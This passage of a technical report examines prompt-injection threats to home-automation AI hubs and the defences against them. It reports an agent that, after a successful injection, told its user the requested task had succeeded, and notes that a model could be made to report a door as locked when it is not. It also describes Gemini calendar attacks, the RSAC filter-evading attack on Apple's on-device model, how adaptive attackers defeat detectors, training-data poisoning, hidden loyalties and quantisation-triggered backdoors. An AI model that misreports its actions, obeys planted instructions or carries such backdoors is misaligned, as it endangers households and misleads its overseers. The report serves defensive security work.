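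The likelihood rating is the average of six scores from 0 to 3. The attack needs a laptop (3), the skills of a computing graduate (2), no special timing (3), the victim's email address (2), less than a day of preparation (3) and a routine action by the victim (2). The average is 2.5, just above the 2.4 threshold for "very likely".

The lower ratings in the last column are less certain because Nassi and colleagues estimated how hard it would be to get past a set of defences, without building the defences and attacking them. Their new scores average 1.17, and the "unlikely" category ends at 1.2. If an attacker needed less than a month to prepare instead of up to a year, the average would rise to 1.33 and the window attack would be high-risk again.

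Google received the findings in February 2025. In its response, it describes requiring explicit user confirmation for risky operations, including device control, along with stricter handling of suspicious links and a classifier that filters out malicious instructions. Google says that it reran the original attacks with many variations and that the defences held. It also calls the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had recorded the attacks on video.

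Gemini's models ran on Google's servers. Running the model in the house would not have stopped the attack, because a local agent connected to the same calendar would have received the same event title.

### An attack on Apple's on-device model

Apple's operating systems include a small language model that apps can use without sending data to a server. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, understands it to have 3 billion parameters, which makes it a much closer match for a hub than Gemini is. RSAC, the organisation behind the RSA security conference, believes that the operating system filters what goes into the model and checks what comes out.

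RSAC's *Rotten Apples* describes how its researchers defeated the model and both filters. They used an automated search to find a string of near-nonsense text that makes the model carry out any instruction placed with it. An attacker can reuse the string and hide it in ordinary prose. To get past the filters, the researchers used a text-encoding trick that disguised forbidden words but left them looking normal on the user's screen.

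The researchers ran 100 trials, and the attack succeeded in 76. Each trial combined a randomly chosen task for the model, a passage from Wikipedia and an offensive sentence they wanted it to produce. They measured only whether the attack made the model produce that sentence, and they didn't involve any appliances. RSAC argues that an attacker could reach any data or function that an app lets the model use. This is plausible, but the trials didn't test it.

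RSAC told Apple about the attack on 15 October 2025, and Apple released protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4 on 24 March 2026. RSAC's *Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?* reports no sign that criminals had used the attack. It roughly estimates, based on app-store reviews, that 100,000 to more than a million people had apps that exposed them to it.

A hub with a downloadable model may be easier to attack in this way. As far as RSAC could tell, apps and users can't read the weights of Apple's model, but anyone can download the weights of Qwen3, Home Assistant's default model. An attacker could search for a similar string in private, then try it on every house that runs the model.

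### Do small models resist less?

Several tests from 2026 include models of different sizes. *INFUSE* planted instructions in material that agents handled as they worked, such as files and tool output. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* hid them in technical documents that a model had to use to write compliance paperwork. *Readable Before Actionable* replaced harmless data in a prompt with hostile text. Shaw gave agents access to email, files and a database, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent carried out the attacker's specific action. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

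| Test | Smaller models | Larger models |
|---|---|---|
| *INFUSE* | Llama-3.2-3B 29.9%, Qwen3-4B 10.4% | Gemma-3-12B 18.7%, Gemma-3-27B 13.8% |
| *When the Spec Sheet Lies* | Qwen2.5-7B 89.7%, Llama-3.1-8B 85.5% | GPT-4o 55.8%, Claude Sonnet 5 10.7% |
| *Readable Before Actionable* | Qwen-2.5 7B 47.0%, Llama-3.1-8B 27.1% | Qwen-2.5 14B 42.5% |
| Shaw | Llama-3.1-8B 0% | GPT-5.6-terra 2.3% |

Larger models often do better, but the choice of test matters more than size for Llama-3.1-8B, which appears three times with results of 85.5%, 27.1% and 0%. Size also doesn't predict the ranking within some tests. Qwen3-4B did better than both Gemma models in *INFUSE*, and in *RIPA* a 70-billion-parameter Llama followed every kind of planted text, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama resisted one kind. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports a public competition with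 about 271,000 attempts against 13 models. Attacks succeeded against all 13, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%, and a model's family and training mattered more than its general ability.

Shaw reports 0% for a model that an earlier benchmark had given 62.8%. Shaw found that 39 of the benchmark's 43 planted instructions had never reached the model. The benchmark also wrongly counted an attack as successful whenever the agent used the tool that the attacker wanted, even if it used the tool for the owner's own task.

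With both faults corrected, the model read the planted text in 41 of 43 cases and never obeyed it. Shaw doesn't call the model safe, because the attacks were fixed in advance and a cruder or better-adapted one might work. With only 43 attacks, the true failure rate could still be nearly 7%.

Small models can also get good scores because they are incompetent. A planted instruction does harm only if three things happen:

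P(harm) = P(model reads it) × P(model follows it) × P(model carries it out correctly)

Suppose a model always reads an attacker's text, follows it 40% of the time, and writes a working command in half of those cases. The attack succeeds 20% of the time. With a new model that follows the text just as often but writes working commands 95% of the time, the rate rises to 38%. In an extreme case, Shaw tested a 7-billion-parameter coding model that couldn't produce one valid tool call in ten trivial tasks, and he rightly reports its security as unmeasurable. Qwen3.5 4B might also look very secure because it often fails to produce commands. It returned an empty list for most of the home commands that Kasnesis and colleagues gave it.

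*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* comes closest to distinguishing models that resist planted instructions from models that are not capable enough to follow them. It tested 13 models on 100 of the planted instructions it had found, asking them to summarise each page in four formats. Small models followed the planted instructions in 4.2% of trials, large open models in 1.2%, and closed commercial models in 0.6%. But many small models failed on the longer formats because the page didn't fit into the prompt. On plain text, where errors were rare, small models did resist less, following the instructions in 8.0% of trials compared with 2.4 to 3.4% for the other groups. The task was summarising and involved no tools, so these percentages don't apply to a model that controls a lock.

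A model's incompetence gives a home little protection, because an attack may need only a short command such as "unlock the front door", which the model has to write correctly for its owners anyway. An attack on a company may need more steps, such as a database query followed by an email.

*More Vulnerable than You Think* (2025) found that larger models were better at resisting obvious attacks but worse at resisting text that imitated a legitimate user instruction. *On Task, Off Track* (2026) tested large models from 2026 on AgentDojo, a standard set of office-style tasks with planted instructions. Attacks with a fixed goal unrelated to the user's task succeeded at most 2.2% of the time on the first try, while attacks that pushed the model towards a wrong result close to that task succeeded up to 16.4% of the time. In the example home, an attack of the second kind might set the hall to 29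 degrees when an adult had asked for 19. Because the adult had asked for a heating change, neither the adult nor the model would treat one as a sign of an attack.

### What detectors catch, and what they cost

The detector that needs the least computing power compares incoming text with known attacks. It would work well against the instructions planted in today's web pages, since 54 recurring patterns account for 95% of those in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*. Checking text against such a short list takes almost no memory or time, but it would miss an instruction that a burglar had worded himself.

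Other defences add a reminder to the prompt or mark outside text as untrusted. *NetInjectBench* (2026) tested these on agents that manage computer networks. Without any defence, Qwen2.5-7B took unsafe actions in 96.25% of attacks and Mistral-7B in 92.5%. With safety instructions in the prompt, the average across the models tested was 13.45% for weak attacks and 37.82% for strong ones. The instructions helped Llama-3.1-8B much more than Qwen2.5-7B, which stayed vulnerable, so a prompt that protects one model may not protect another.

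A judge is a language model that compares each proposed command with what the user asked for. In *NetInjectBench*, it still let through 15% of strong attacks. Shaw's judge did worse, missing the only successful attack on GPT-5.6-terra and blocking 6% of legitimate tool calls. The agent in that attack told the user only that the requested task had succeeded, so an owner can't rely on the agent to report its own mistakes.

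Recognising an attack doesn't always stop a model from obeying it. In six of the summarising trials, a model pointed out the planted instruction and then followed it.

Nassi and colleagues suggest running each request twice, once with the outside text and once without, and asking the user to confirm if the planned actions differ. This check doesn't need a list of known attacks, but it would also interrupt legitimate requests that depend on outside text. If an adult says "warm the house before my first meeting", the agent can't choose a time without reading the calendar, so the planned actions should differ.

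These checks compete for a small computer's memory and processing time. Using the hub's own model as the judge saves the half-gigabyte that a separate guard model would need, but the hub then has to run its model again for each proposed command. Checking camera images takes far more of both. The vision model that Zhang and colleagues used needs about 60 GB of memory and took 4.9 to 8.6 seconds per decision on a data-centre graphics card. They conclude that it can't run all the time in a home.

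False alarms are also a problem. An agent might read 200 pieces of outside text a day, of which one a month is hostile. If its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless text, the household would get about 60 false alarms a month and at most one real one. Most people would stop reading the warnings before the real one arrived.

### Attackers who adapt

These error rates come mostly from attacks written without knowledge of the defence. An attacker who knows the defence can do much better. Shaw cites a 2025 study in which Zhan and colleagues broke eight defences against prompt injection by adapting the attack to each, with success rates above 50%. RSAC's researchers similarly got past Apple's filters by choosing a disguise that the filters didn't detect.

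An attacker who learns nothing from a failed attempt can still easily try again, for example by sending another calendar invitation. If a detector misses 15% of attacks and each attempt is independent, five attempts give a 56% chance that at least one gets through (1 − 0.85⁵). Real attempts aren't fully independent, but *On Task, Off Track* shows a similar rise. When attacks aimed for a wrong result close to the user's task, 13.7% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, a large model, on the first try, and 32.4% succeeded within three tries.

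A detector can therefore support a tested guarantee at best, and only for attacks like those in the test. It is worth having on a hub because it removes copied attacks, which make up most of the attacks on the web. That may be enough for a lamp, but detection alone can't support the adults' claim that the front door stays locked unless one of them wants it open. For that, the hub needs a limit that holds even when the detector misses an attack, such as a confirmation that the model can't skip or a design that keeps outside text away from the component that issues commands.

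## What limits still hold when the model has been fooled?

The usual way to limit a model that has obeyed the wrong person is to treat each of its commands as a proposal and let ordinary software decide whether to carry it out. That software may have bugs, but it doesn't follow instructions written in an email. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. They doubt that a general-purpose agent can meet this standard with current models, so their designs give up the ability to do some tasks.

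Suppose an adult in the household asks the agent to go through the new email. A message from a stranger contains an order to unlock the front door, and the model follows it by writing a correct unlock command. The software between the model and the lock now determines whether the door opens.

### Checking the command itself

A validator compares each command with a list of known devices, actions and permitted values. *Device Context Protocol* (Yang, 2026) describes one for cheap home devices. Each device comes with a file that lists its commands, the unit and range of every number, and the permission each command needs. The units matter because a model told to "raise the temperature to 72" may send 72 to a heater that works in Celsius. A program on the hub rejects any command that doesn't fit the file or that needs a permission the current session lacks. Some commands allow a dry run, in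 which the device predicts the result without changing anything.

Yang tested the validator on a smart lamp with three commands: set the brightness, set a text label, and reboot. Five large models received 60 hostile prompts and produced 675 commands. The validator rejected all 138 attempts to reboot the lamp because the session didn't have permission to do that. MCP, a common standard for connecting models to tools, doesn't include such permissions in its command descriptions and would have let all 138 through. The range check had fewer commands to reject, because a model asked for a brightness of 200 usually sent 100.

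The prompt-injection tests produced 160 commands. Seven were reboots, and the other 153 put the attacker's text into the lamp's label. The validator stopped all seven reboots and 118 of the labels, or 78% of all the commands. It stopped that many only because Yang had added limits on text length and format after an earlier run let every label through. The 35 labels that got through could still cause trouble on a hub that puts device names in its prompt. None of the five models was small enough for a hub. Yang excluded a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model because it produced no readable commands.

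If an email fooled the model into sending commands, a validator would reject one to set the boiler to 90 degrees but allow one to unlock the front door, because the door is a known device and unlocking it is a normal action. In *SMH-Bench* (2026), a simulated home that rejects invalid names, types and ranges, the lock and unlock commands take no values, so a range check cannot block them. *LocalIntent* (2026) validates building commands written by local models, but this validation does not show whether a command is the one the user wanted. The paper evaluates that separately, using reference answers that a hub in a real home would not have.

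### Taking the lock out of reach

Least privilege means giving each program only the permissions its task needs. Going through the email requires the mailbox and the speaker, so the hub can give the model only those two tools for this request. The unlock command then fails because the model has no access to the lock. Without this limit, the agent is a confused deputy, a program that someone else tricks into using its legitimate permissions.

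The hub can set permissions by task or by risk. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues mention a simple way to set them by task, in which the model commits to a set of tools at the start and the controlling software disables the rest. Zhou prefers tiers of risk that require stronger confirmation as they rise from ordinary questions to lights and heating, then to cameras and door locks. He also describes HearthNet, a system whose agents need a time-limited authorisation, called an execution lease, before they can operate anything. In the example home, pressing a button in the hall could give the agent a two-minute lease on the lock. Without a lease, the agent could not unlock the door, even if an email fooled the model at three in the morning.

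Least privilege stops working once a task needs both outside text and a dangerous tool. If an adult says "Check whether the cleaner has written, and let her in", the model needs access to the inbox and the lock at the same time. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) describes an office equivalent, in which an agent with permission to send email can leak private data in a plausible email.

### What Google withholds from Gemini

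Google has applied a fixed form of least privilege to a whole product. When it connected its Gemini app to home devices in 2024, it barred the app from some actions on gates, cameras, locks, doors and garage doors. For those actions, the app linked to the separate Google Home app, where the user could operate the device by hand. Willison (2024), in *Control your smart home devices with the Gemini mobile app on Android*, took this as a sign that Google had considered prompt injection "at least a bit". T3, a technology magazine, reported that the Gemini extension also couldn't handle camera video or preset routines.

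Gemini's limit on unlocking remains, but several other limits have loosened. According to Google's later help page, Gemini still can't unlock a door or complete security actions that require a PIN. A Google community specialist told a user named ElPell that Gemini also blocks opening a garage door from a watch. Routines now work on Android, although Gemini skips any step it doesn't support. On Google's speakers, Gemini for Home, a related assistant, accepts "lock the front door", according to Android Authority. Google's release notes (2026) list a new automation that can arm a security system but not yet disarm it, and new voice commands to preheat an oven and search live camera video.

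Allowing an assistant to lock a door but not unlock it is a sensible compromise. A false command to lock may strand somebody outside, but it doesn't let a burglar in. This approach relies on a list of dangerous devices, which can be incomplete. Google's examples in 2024 did not include windows, and the calendar attack by Nassi and colleagues opened an apartment's windows the following year. The oven command deserves the same scrutiny, since an oven that starts in an empty house is arguably more dangerous than an unlocked door.

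### Deciding before reading

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns that keep untrusted text from influencing the choice of action. The most restrictive is the action-selector, in which the model turns a request into a predefined command and never sees the result. If someone asked about the week, the model would choose "read the calendar", and speech software would read the titles aloud. An instruction planted in a title would sound odd, but the model would never receive it. The household would lose summaries and any answer that depends on what the calendar says.

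Plan-then-execute is more useful. The model writes a fixed list of steps from the adult's request alone, before the hub opens the email. For "Go through my new email", the steps are to read the messages and speak a summary. The stranger's order arrives after the list is complete, so it can't add an unlock step. But it can still change the contents of the planned steps. If the adult asks the agent to warm the house before the first meeting, a false calendar entry can start the boiler at 3 am, though it can't make the agent operate a different device.

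The hub also has to keep text retrieved for earlier requests out of new plans. Committing to a plan for each request would not protect it from the delayed attack on Gemini if the calendar titles stayed in the conversation, because the model would see them when planning a response to "thanks".

### Labels that travel with the data

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries it along as the agent uses the data. The idea is older than language models. *SPA* (2026) traces it to a rule by Biba, that untrustworthy data should not influence actions that need trustworthy inputs. For a household agent, the rule can be written as:

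action a runs only if trust(x) ≥ required(a) for every input x that influenced a

The hub runs a command only if the least trusted input behind it meets the trust level that the command requires. Suppose the owner's words have a trust level of 2, the home's own sensors 1, and anything an outsider can write 0. Unlocking the door requires 2, turning on the hall light requires 1, and reading something aloud requires 0. If the only input is an adult saying "Unlock the door", its trust level is 2 and the hub runs the command. If the model writes the same command after reading a stranger's email, the lowest trust level is 0, so the hub refuses without having to recognise the email as an attack. It can still read the email aloud, since that requires only 0.

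FIDES, a Microsoft system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe, uses two levels, trusted (T) and untrusted (U). Combining any untrusted input with trusted ones gives U. If ℓ₀ is the label on the choice of tool and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the labels on the values it receives, a consequential action runs only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

where ⊔ means "combine". Labelling the values separately also allows finer rules. An owner could require a trusted recipient for an email and still let its text quote a web page.

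Software can't tell which sentence in a prompt caused a model's answer, so the safe assumption is that all of them did. But this soon makes the agent useless. Once it has read one email, its whole conversation is labelled untrusted, and it would refuse an adult who then said "Now unlock the door for the cleaner". *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) confirms that such labels can quickly become too restrictive.

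FIDES avoids the problem by hiding the email from the planning model. It stores the text under a name such as "email_1", which the planning model can pass to a tool without seeing the contents. A second, quarantined model with no tools reads the text and answers questions about it. Willison proposed this division, the dual-LLM pattern, in 2023. Costa and colleagues add a limit on the answer's form. A policy may accept a yes or no, which carries one bit of information, but reject a sentence, which could carry a new instruction. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the second model keep some tools, with tighter limits once it has read untrusted data.

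On the AgentDojo tasks, FIDES stopped every attack when it enforced its policies. Hiding the text without checking the policies did not prevent practical attacks. With the checks on, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic planner when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 reasoning model. Hiding the text without the checks reduced completed tasks by 6.3%. GPT-4o and o1 are large hosted models, so the effect on task completion may be very different on a hub.

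FIDES also attaches labels for privacy, but they don't cover everything an outsider can infer from the agent's actions. If the agent turns off all the lights because a private calendar entry shows that the family is away, a burglar in the street learns that too. Costa and colleagues accept this because a stricter rule would forbid too many actions. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the guarantee is weakest where data can determine what a program does next, which is common in software that runs on language models.

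### CaMeL: a program instead of a conversation

CaMeL, from Google DeepMind, combines a fixed plan with labels. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain that a privileged model reads only the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call it checks a policy, which is itself a small piece of code. For the adult's request, the program might be:

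```
mail = read_email(latest=1)
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", mail)
speak(summary)
```

This program cannot unlock a door, whatever the email contains. But if the adult says "Unlock whichever door the cleaner asks for in her email", the program has to include an unlock command that takes the door's name from the email. With a fixed plan alone, someone who forged that email could choose the door. In CaMeL, the name is still labelled as coming from the email, so a policy can block the command.

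The guarantee depends on the interpreter and policies being correct, and using Python makes this harder to establish. *Operationalizing CaMeL* notes that several of the language's features make a program difficult to analyse before it runs.

Recent tests show that protecting an agent can make it less useful. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that its new attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time with no defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. With PromptArmor, 7.5% of attacks succeeded and the agent completed 90% of its tasks. The percentages are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 cases, so the difference in security between the two defences may be only two attacks. PromptArmor would be a reasonable choice for an agent that controls lamps, but hardly for one that can unlock the front door.

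The older AgentDojo attacks no longer reveal much about the newest models. *Language-Based Agent Control* reports that every model it evaluated resisted all 105 attacks, even with enforcement switched off. The attacks still work on small models, so the benchmark is more informative for a hub.

### The same designs on small models

*CapLite* (Xu, Liu and Nakayama, 2026) tests four existing defences and its own on 15 models that anyone can download, 13 of which have between 1.7 and 12 billion parameters. In each existing defence, the agent's own model writes something that software then enforces: a list of permissions in Progent, a graph of planned tool calls in IPIGuard, a sequence of steps with limits on their values in DRIFT, and a program in CaMeL. The table gives averages across the 15 models and results for Qwen3-4B, a close match for Home Assistant's default model.

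| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Successful attacks (of 13,935) | Tokens per task | Qwen3-4B: tasks completed | Qwen3-4B: successful attacks (of 929) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4% | 2,322 | 28,000 | 33.0% | 115 |
| Progent | 43.8% | 676 | 63,400 | 26.8% | 37 |
| IPIGuard | 40.1% | 435 | 60,500 | 38.1% | 47 |
| DRIFT | 35.7% | 214 | 28,100 | 37.1% | 37 |
| CaMeL | 24.9% | 20 | 93,700 | 19.6% | 2 |
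| CapLite | 28.1% | 0 | 17,100 | 22.7% | 0 |

Attacks get through when a model writes its own permissions badly. Larger models didn't fix this under Progent, where the attack success rate rose from 3.0% on the smallest Qwen3 model to 14.2% on the largest. A badly written CaMeL program usually fails to run, which is safer but leaves the task undone. Granite-4.2-8B, for example, returned no code at all in 68% of runs.

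CapLite takes security decisions away from the model. Fixed rules sort the tools into those that read and those that change something, based on the verbs in their names and descriptions. Given only the user's request, the model commits to a list of changes. It can then look things up, but it can't add to the list. Before each change, ordinary code checks that every value that determines whom or what the change affects appears in the user's request. If a value is missing, CapLite prompts the user.

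Stopping the model from adding changes after it reads outside text and running a final check were both necessary. On eight of the models, 53 of 7,432 attacks succeeded without the first protection, 106 succeeded without the second, and none succeeded with both. The guarantee doesn't cover what the agent tells the user, so a planted instruction could still make it say that the door is locked when it isn't.

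Most of CapLite's lost tasks come from poor planning by small models. In 43% of its failures without an attack, the plan left out a change that the task required. CaMeL can be the better choice for a model that writes good programs. Under attack, Gemma 4 E4B completed 36.6% of tasks with CaMeL and 24.3% with CapLite.

AgentDojo covers office work, chat, banking and travel, and CapLite would need changes before it could run a home. Its list of verbs doesn't include "unlock", "open" or "turn", so it would refuse a tool whose name and description began with those words. A bigger problem is that the model on a Home Assistant hub mostly gets the vague requests. "It's freezing in here" names neither a device nor a temperature, so CapLite would have to ask the adult about both. (When an agent should ask is the subject of a later section.)

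### Limits inside the appliance

The limits described so far run on the hub, so they fail if an intruder takes it over. Yang's design has this weakness by default, since the devices rely on the hub to check every command. An interlock inside the appliance would still work. Many ovens, for example, have a thermal cut-out that disconnects the heating element above a fixed temperature. The cut-out takes no commands, so neither the model nor the hub can override it.

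An interlock protects only against the dangers its designer had in mind. The cut-out stops an oven from overheating, but it won't turn off an oven left at 200 degrees for six hours in an empty house. A separate timer in the oven could do that. A lock could refuse remote commands at night and require a code on its own keypad. The code should never pass through the model, because a code spoken to the agent could end up in the same prompt as an attacker's text.

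Google tells users that its home controls are for convenience only and that they should not rely on Gemini where a failure to start or stop something could cause injury. An oven maker should assume that some households will rely on it anyway.

### When the household wants an exception

Some useful requests require the agent to act on what an outsider writes. Suppose the adults want the garage to open when a courier emails that she is outside. The label rule forbids this, because the email influences the decision and has a trust of 0. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) acknowledges that strict labels can stop an agent from completing legitimate tasks.

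Defenders of labels reply that the owner can authorise a narrow exception, which the software enforces like any other rule. The quarantined model would answer only yes or no to "Does this email say that the courier is outside?" The owner's rule would fix everything else, allowing only the garage door to open, only on Tuesdays between ten and noon, and only for messages from one verified sender. A stranger could then no longer use an email to choose which door opens or when.

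This reply is good but incomplete, because a single bit is all an attacker needs if a yes opens the garage. Anyone who gets into the courier's email account on a Tuesday morning can still get into the garage. For a visitor who comes every week, such as the cleaner, a personal code for the lock is simpler and avoids the exception.

### Harm from permitted commands

In the burglary described earlier, the model turned off the camera and unlocked the door using only allowed commands. Labels would stop this if a stranger's email had caused it, but not if the cause was the model's own mistake or hidden behaviour, because every input could then be labelled trusted. Costa and colleagues note that models can cause similar harm by misreading the user's intentions.

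CaMeL checks each command as it comes, so it has no natural way to express a rule about a whole sequence. Nikolaou and colleagues built CaMeLoT to add this. It converts the model's program into a map of all the states the program could reach, and a standard verification tool searches every path through the map before anything runs. In the notation they use, a household could require:

Always(unlocked(front door) ⇒ on(hall camera))

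Always(unlocked(front door) ⇒ Eventually(locked(front door)))

The burglar's program would break the first rule but satisfy the second. CaMeLoT would return the offending path to the model and prompt it for a new plan. It treats loops cautiously, so it may also reject some safe plans. Nikolaou and colleagues evaluated it on office tasks, security operations and attempts to extract prompts, but not in a home.

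A check on one program can miss a harmful sequence spread over several requests. If one program turns the camera off at nine and another sends an unlock command at eleven, neither looks wrong on its own. The hub can catch this by checking the camera's actual state whenever an unlock command arrives. Automations can also conflict. Zhou describes SHACR, which represents devices and their states as a graph, finds conflicting rules and checks proposed repairs before they take effect. Its tests covered 203 rules and 70 apartment layouts.

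All of these checks depend on somebody foreseeing the danger. Nobody can list every harmful sequence of actions, but a household may have only a few outcomes it really wants to prevent, such as a door left open with nobody home. Rules against those outcomes cover many sequences.

### Who writes the rules?

Most households won't write policies in Python or temporal logic, and the results for Progent are a strong argument against having a small model write them. The permissions the small model wrote both let attacks through and blocked legitimate work.

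CapLite derives its rules from the descriptions that tools already have. Xu and colleagues found that its classifications matched a language model's labels for all 74 tools and for 57 of the 79 values that those tools accept. Of the other 22 values, CapLite classified 5 more strictly and 17 more loosely, the latter mostly because it doesn't treat dates and times as sensitive. That may be tolerable for a calendar, but an oven's start time matters a great deal.

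It makes more sense for makers to write default rules for each type of device. A home has fewer types of device than an office has tasks, and one careful rule for locks could serve thousands of houses. Yang's missing text limits show that even a specialist can overlook something, but a maker can fix such a gap once for everybody.

Owners will still want to change some defaults, but the agent must not be able to do it for them. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) rejects Home Assistant's standard interface for language models, partly because it excludes administrative tasks. The paper instead uses custom tools, with access that the user can revoke instantly, and leaves critical devices out of the test home. In a home with a real lock, the exclusion is worth keeping, because an attacker whose email can't make the agent unlock the door could otherwise use it to make the agent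 change the rule that keeps the door locked.

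## How can an owner know what is inside the model?

The limits on a hub protect a household only if the hub runs the software and model that the owners think it runs. Owners therefore need to know whether the model file is the one the maker released, whether the hub is running that file now, and whether the model behaves as the maker claims. Hashes and digital signatures can identify the released file, and secure boot and attestation can identify what the hub is running. None of these tools tests behaviour, so a model trained to open the door for a stranger passes all of them if the maker has signed it.

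Reading a model's file doesn't tell an owner much about what the model will do. A reviewer can search an ordinary program for the word "unlock" and see what leads to it, but a 4-billion-parameter model is a list of four billion numbers, and nobody can reliably find a hidden behaviour by looking through them.

### From a signed file to a check on the phone

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the common SHA-256 standard. Changing a single weight in a 2 GB model produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another file with the same hash. The maker signs the hash with a private key and sends the signature with the file. The hub computes the hash itself and checks the signature with the maker's public key.

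A hash printed on a download page is weaker evidence than a signature, because an intruder who can replace the file can often replace the hash too. When a volunteer compresses a model, the file changes and the original developer's signature no longer matches it, so the compressed copy has at most the volunteer's signature.

Secure boot extends the check to the whole start-up. A small program fixed in the chip at the factory checks the boot loader, the boot loader checks the operating system, and the operating system checks the program that runs the model. That program checks the model file before loading it. If any check fails, the hub stops. The maker has to add the model check deliberately, because secure boot often covers only the operating system and treats the model as ordinary data.

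For the owner's phone to verify all this, each stage also records the hash of the next one in a security chip. Software can't overwrite the record, but only extend it:

new value = H(old value ‖ hash of the next component)

H is the hash function and ‖ means the two numbers are joined end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order, so a different model gives a different final value even if everything before it was genuine. As in the hub's check on the lock, the phone sends the hub a random number and gets back a signature, but this signature also covers the final value. The random number prevents a compromised hub from replaying an old answer. The phone then looks up the final value in a list of approved ones.

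Someone has to publish the list. If the maker is the sole publisher, a successful check shows the adults only that the hub runs what the maker wants.

*Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, cites an attestation scheme for tiny machine-learning devices, which are much smaller than a hub. But the hardware at the start of the chain can be faulty. The New Indian Express reports that Kaspersky, a security company, found a flaw in the start-up code built into several Qualcomm chipsets. The flaw could in some cases give an attacker full control of a device, and makers generally can't rewrite such code after the chip has left the factory. The newspaper also describes a flaw in AMD's EPYC server processors that let a malicious cloud provider forge attestations. AMD has released patches. This flaw matters to homes with cloud fallback, where the owner may rely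 on an attestation from the provider's server.

### A signed update with a changed model

Suppose somebody with access to the training data for version 8 of the hub's software adds examples that make the model open the front door when it receives a chosen signal. The maker doesn't notice and signs the release. Every check then works as designed, so the hub accepts the signature, starts normally and reports an approved value, and the phone shows a green tick.

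Attestation still lets the adults see when the model has changed. The phone can show that this week's hash differs from last week's, and the adults can postpone the new version if the maker lets them. Postponing every update would be a mistake because the same update may also repair a security flaw. A maker can avoid this conflict by signing the model and the surrounding software separately, since the software often needs repairs within days, while a new model should first go through a fresh round of safety tests. The hub should also reject old versions with known flaws, since their signatures remain valid.

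A maker could go further and enter the hash of every release in a public log that nobody can edit afterwards. Hubs would accept only models in the log, so the maker couldn't quietly send a special version to one household. An independent laboratory could add its own signature to versions it has tested. Both measures are worth having, but the laboratory's signature is only as good as its tests. (The law on updates is a matter for a later section.)

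### Hidden behaviour, and how little data it takes

A backdoor is behaviour that appears only when a particular trigger is present. In the example home, the model might unlock the door when it reads an odd phrase in a calendar title. Without the phrase, the model acts normally, so months of ordinary use would not reveal the backdoor.

A hidden loyalty is broader because the model covertly favours a particular person or company in a range of situations and chooses how to do so. A household agent with a hidden loyalty to a repair firm might exaggerate an oven fault, recommend the firm's service, or advise against a cheaper part, and none of these answers would look strange on its own.

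An attacker can create a backdoor by planting documents in the text a developer collects for training. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that the attacker must control a fixed percentage of that text in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, a joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. They trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and put 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents in the training text. The backdoor was meant to make a model write gibberish after a trigger phrase.

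The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents, but not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's, so success depended on the number of documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the text. The example home's 4-billion-parameter model is within the range of sizes tested. However, Souly and colleagues trained these models on roughly 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, and developers now often train small models on far more.

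They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the stage a hub maker is most likely to do itself. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed. For a given number of poisoned examples, the backdoor worked about as often with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. The model still refused normally without the trigger, and its scores on standard ability tests stayed about the same. HomeLLaMA's household training set, with about 14,000 examples, falls within that range. A maker who buys such a set from a contractor therefore can't assume that the clean examples will cancel out a few poisoned ones.

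These results don't show that a stranger can plant a door-opening backdoor through the public web, because writing gibberish is much simpler than issuing a correct command to a lock. The study also didn't test whether a backdoor from pretraining survives the later stages that turn a model into an assistant. In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German.

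Models small enough to run in a household can also have hidden loyalties. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to favour a particular politician by encouraging users who already held extreme views to act on those views. At all three sizes, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of the conversations meant to activate it. It appeared in at most 2.5% of similar conversations without the activating condition and at most 1% of those about a different politician. Training in the loyalty took far more data than a simple backdoor, so the company that trains the model is a more likely source than an outsider who publishes poisoned text online.

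### Behaviour that appears only after compression

An attacker can design a backdoor that activates when the model is quantised, rather than in response to a phrase. The rules for rounding weights are public, so whoever prepares a model can work out how its quantised copy will behave. The 16-bit original may then pass every test while the 4-bit copy on the hub behaves differently. The household or the maker can unknowingly activate the backdoor by quantising the model.

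This is possible because the particular rounding errors in a file can shift a model's safety behaviour, as Kaya found. The shifts Kaya found were accidental, but someone who chooses the original weights has some control over the rounding errors and can aim for a shift.

A laboratory's signature on the 16-bit original doesn't cover the compressed 4-bit copy that hubs load, so the laboratory has to test and sign that copy. If a household compresses a model itself, no laboratory has tested the resulting file.

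### How well do audits work?

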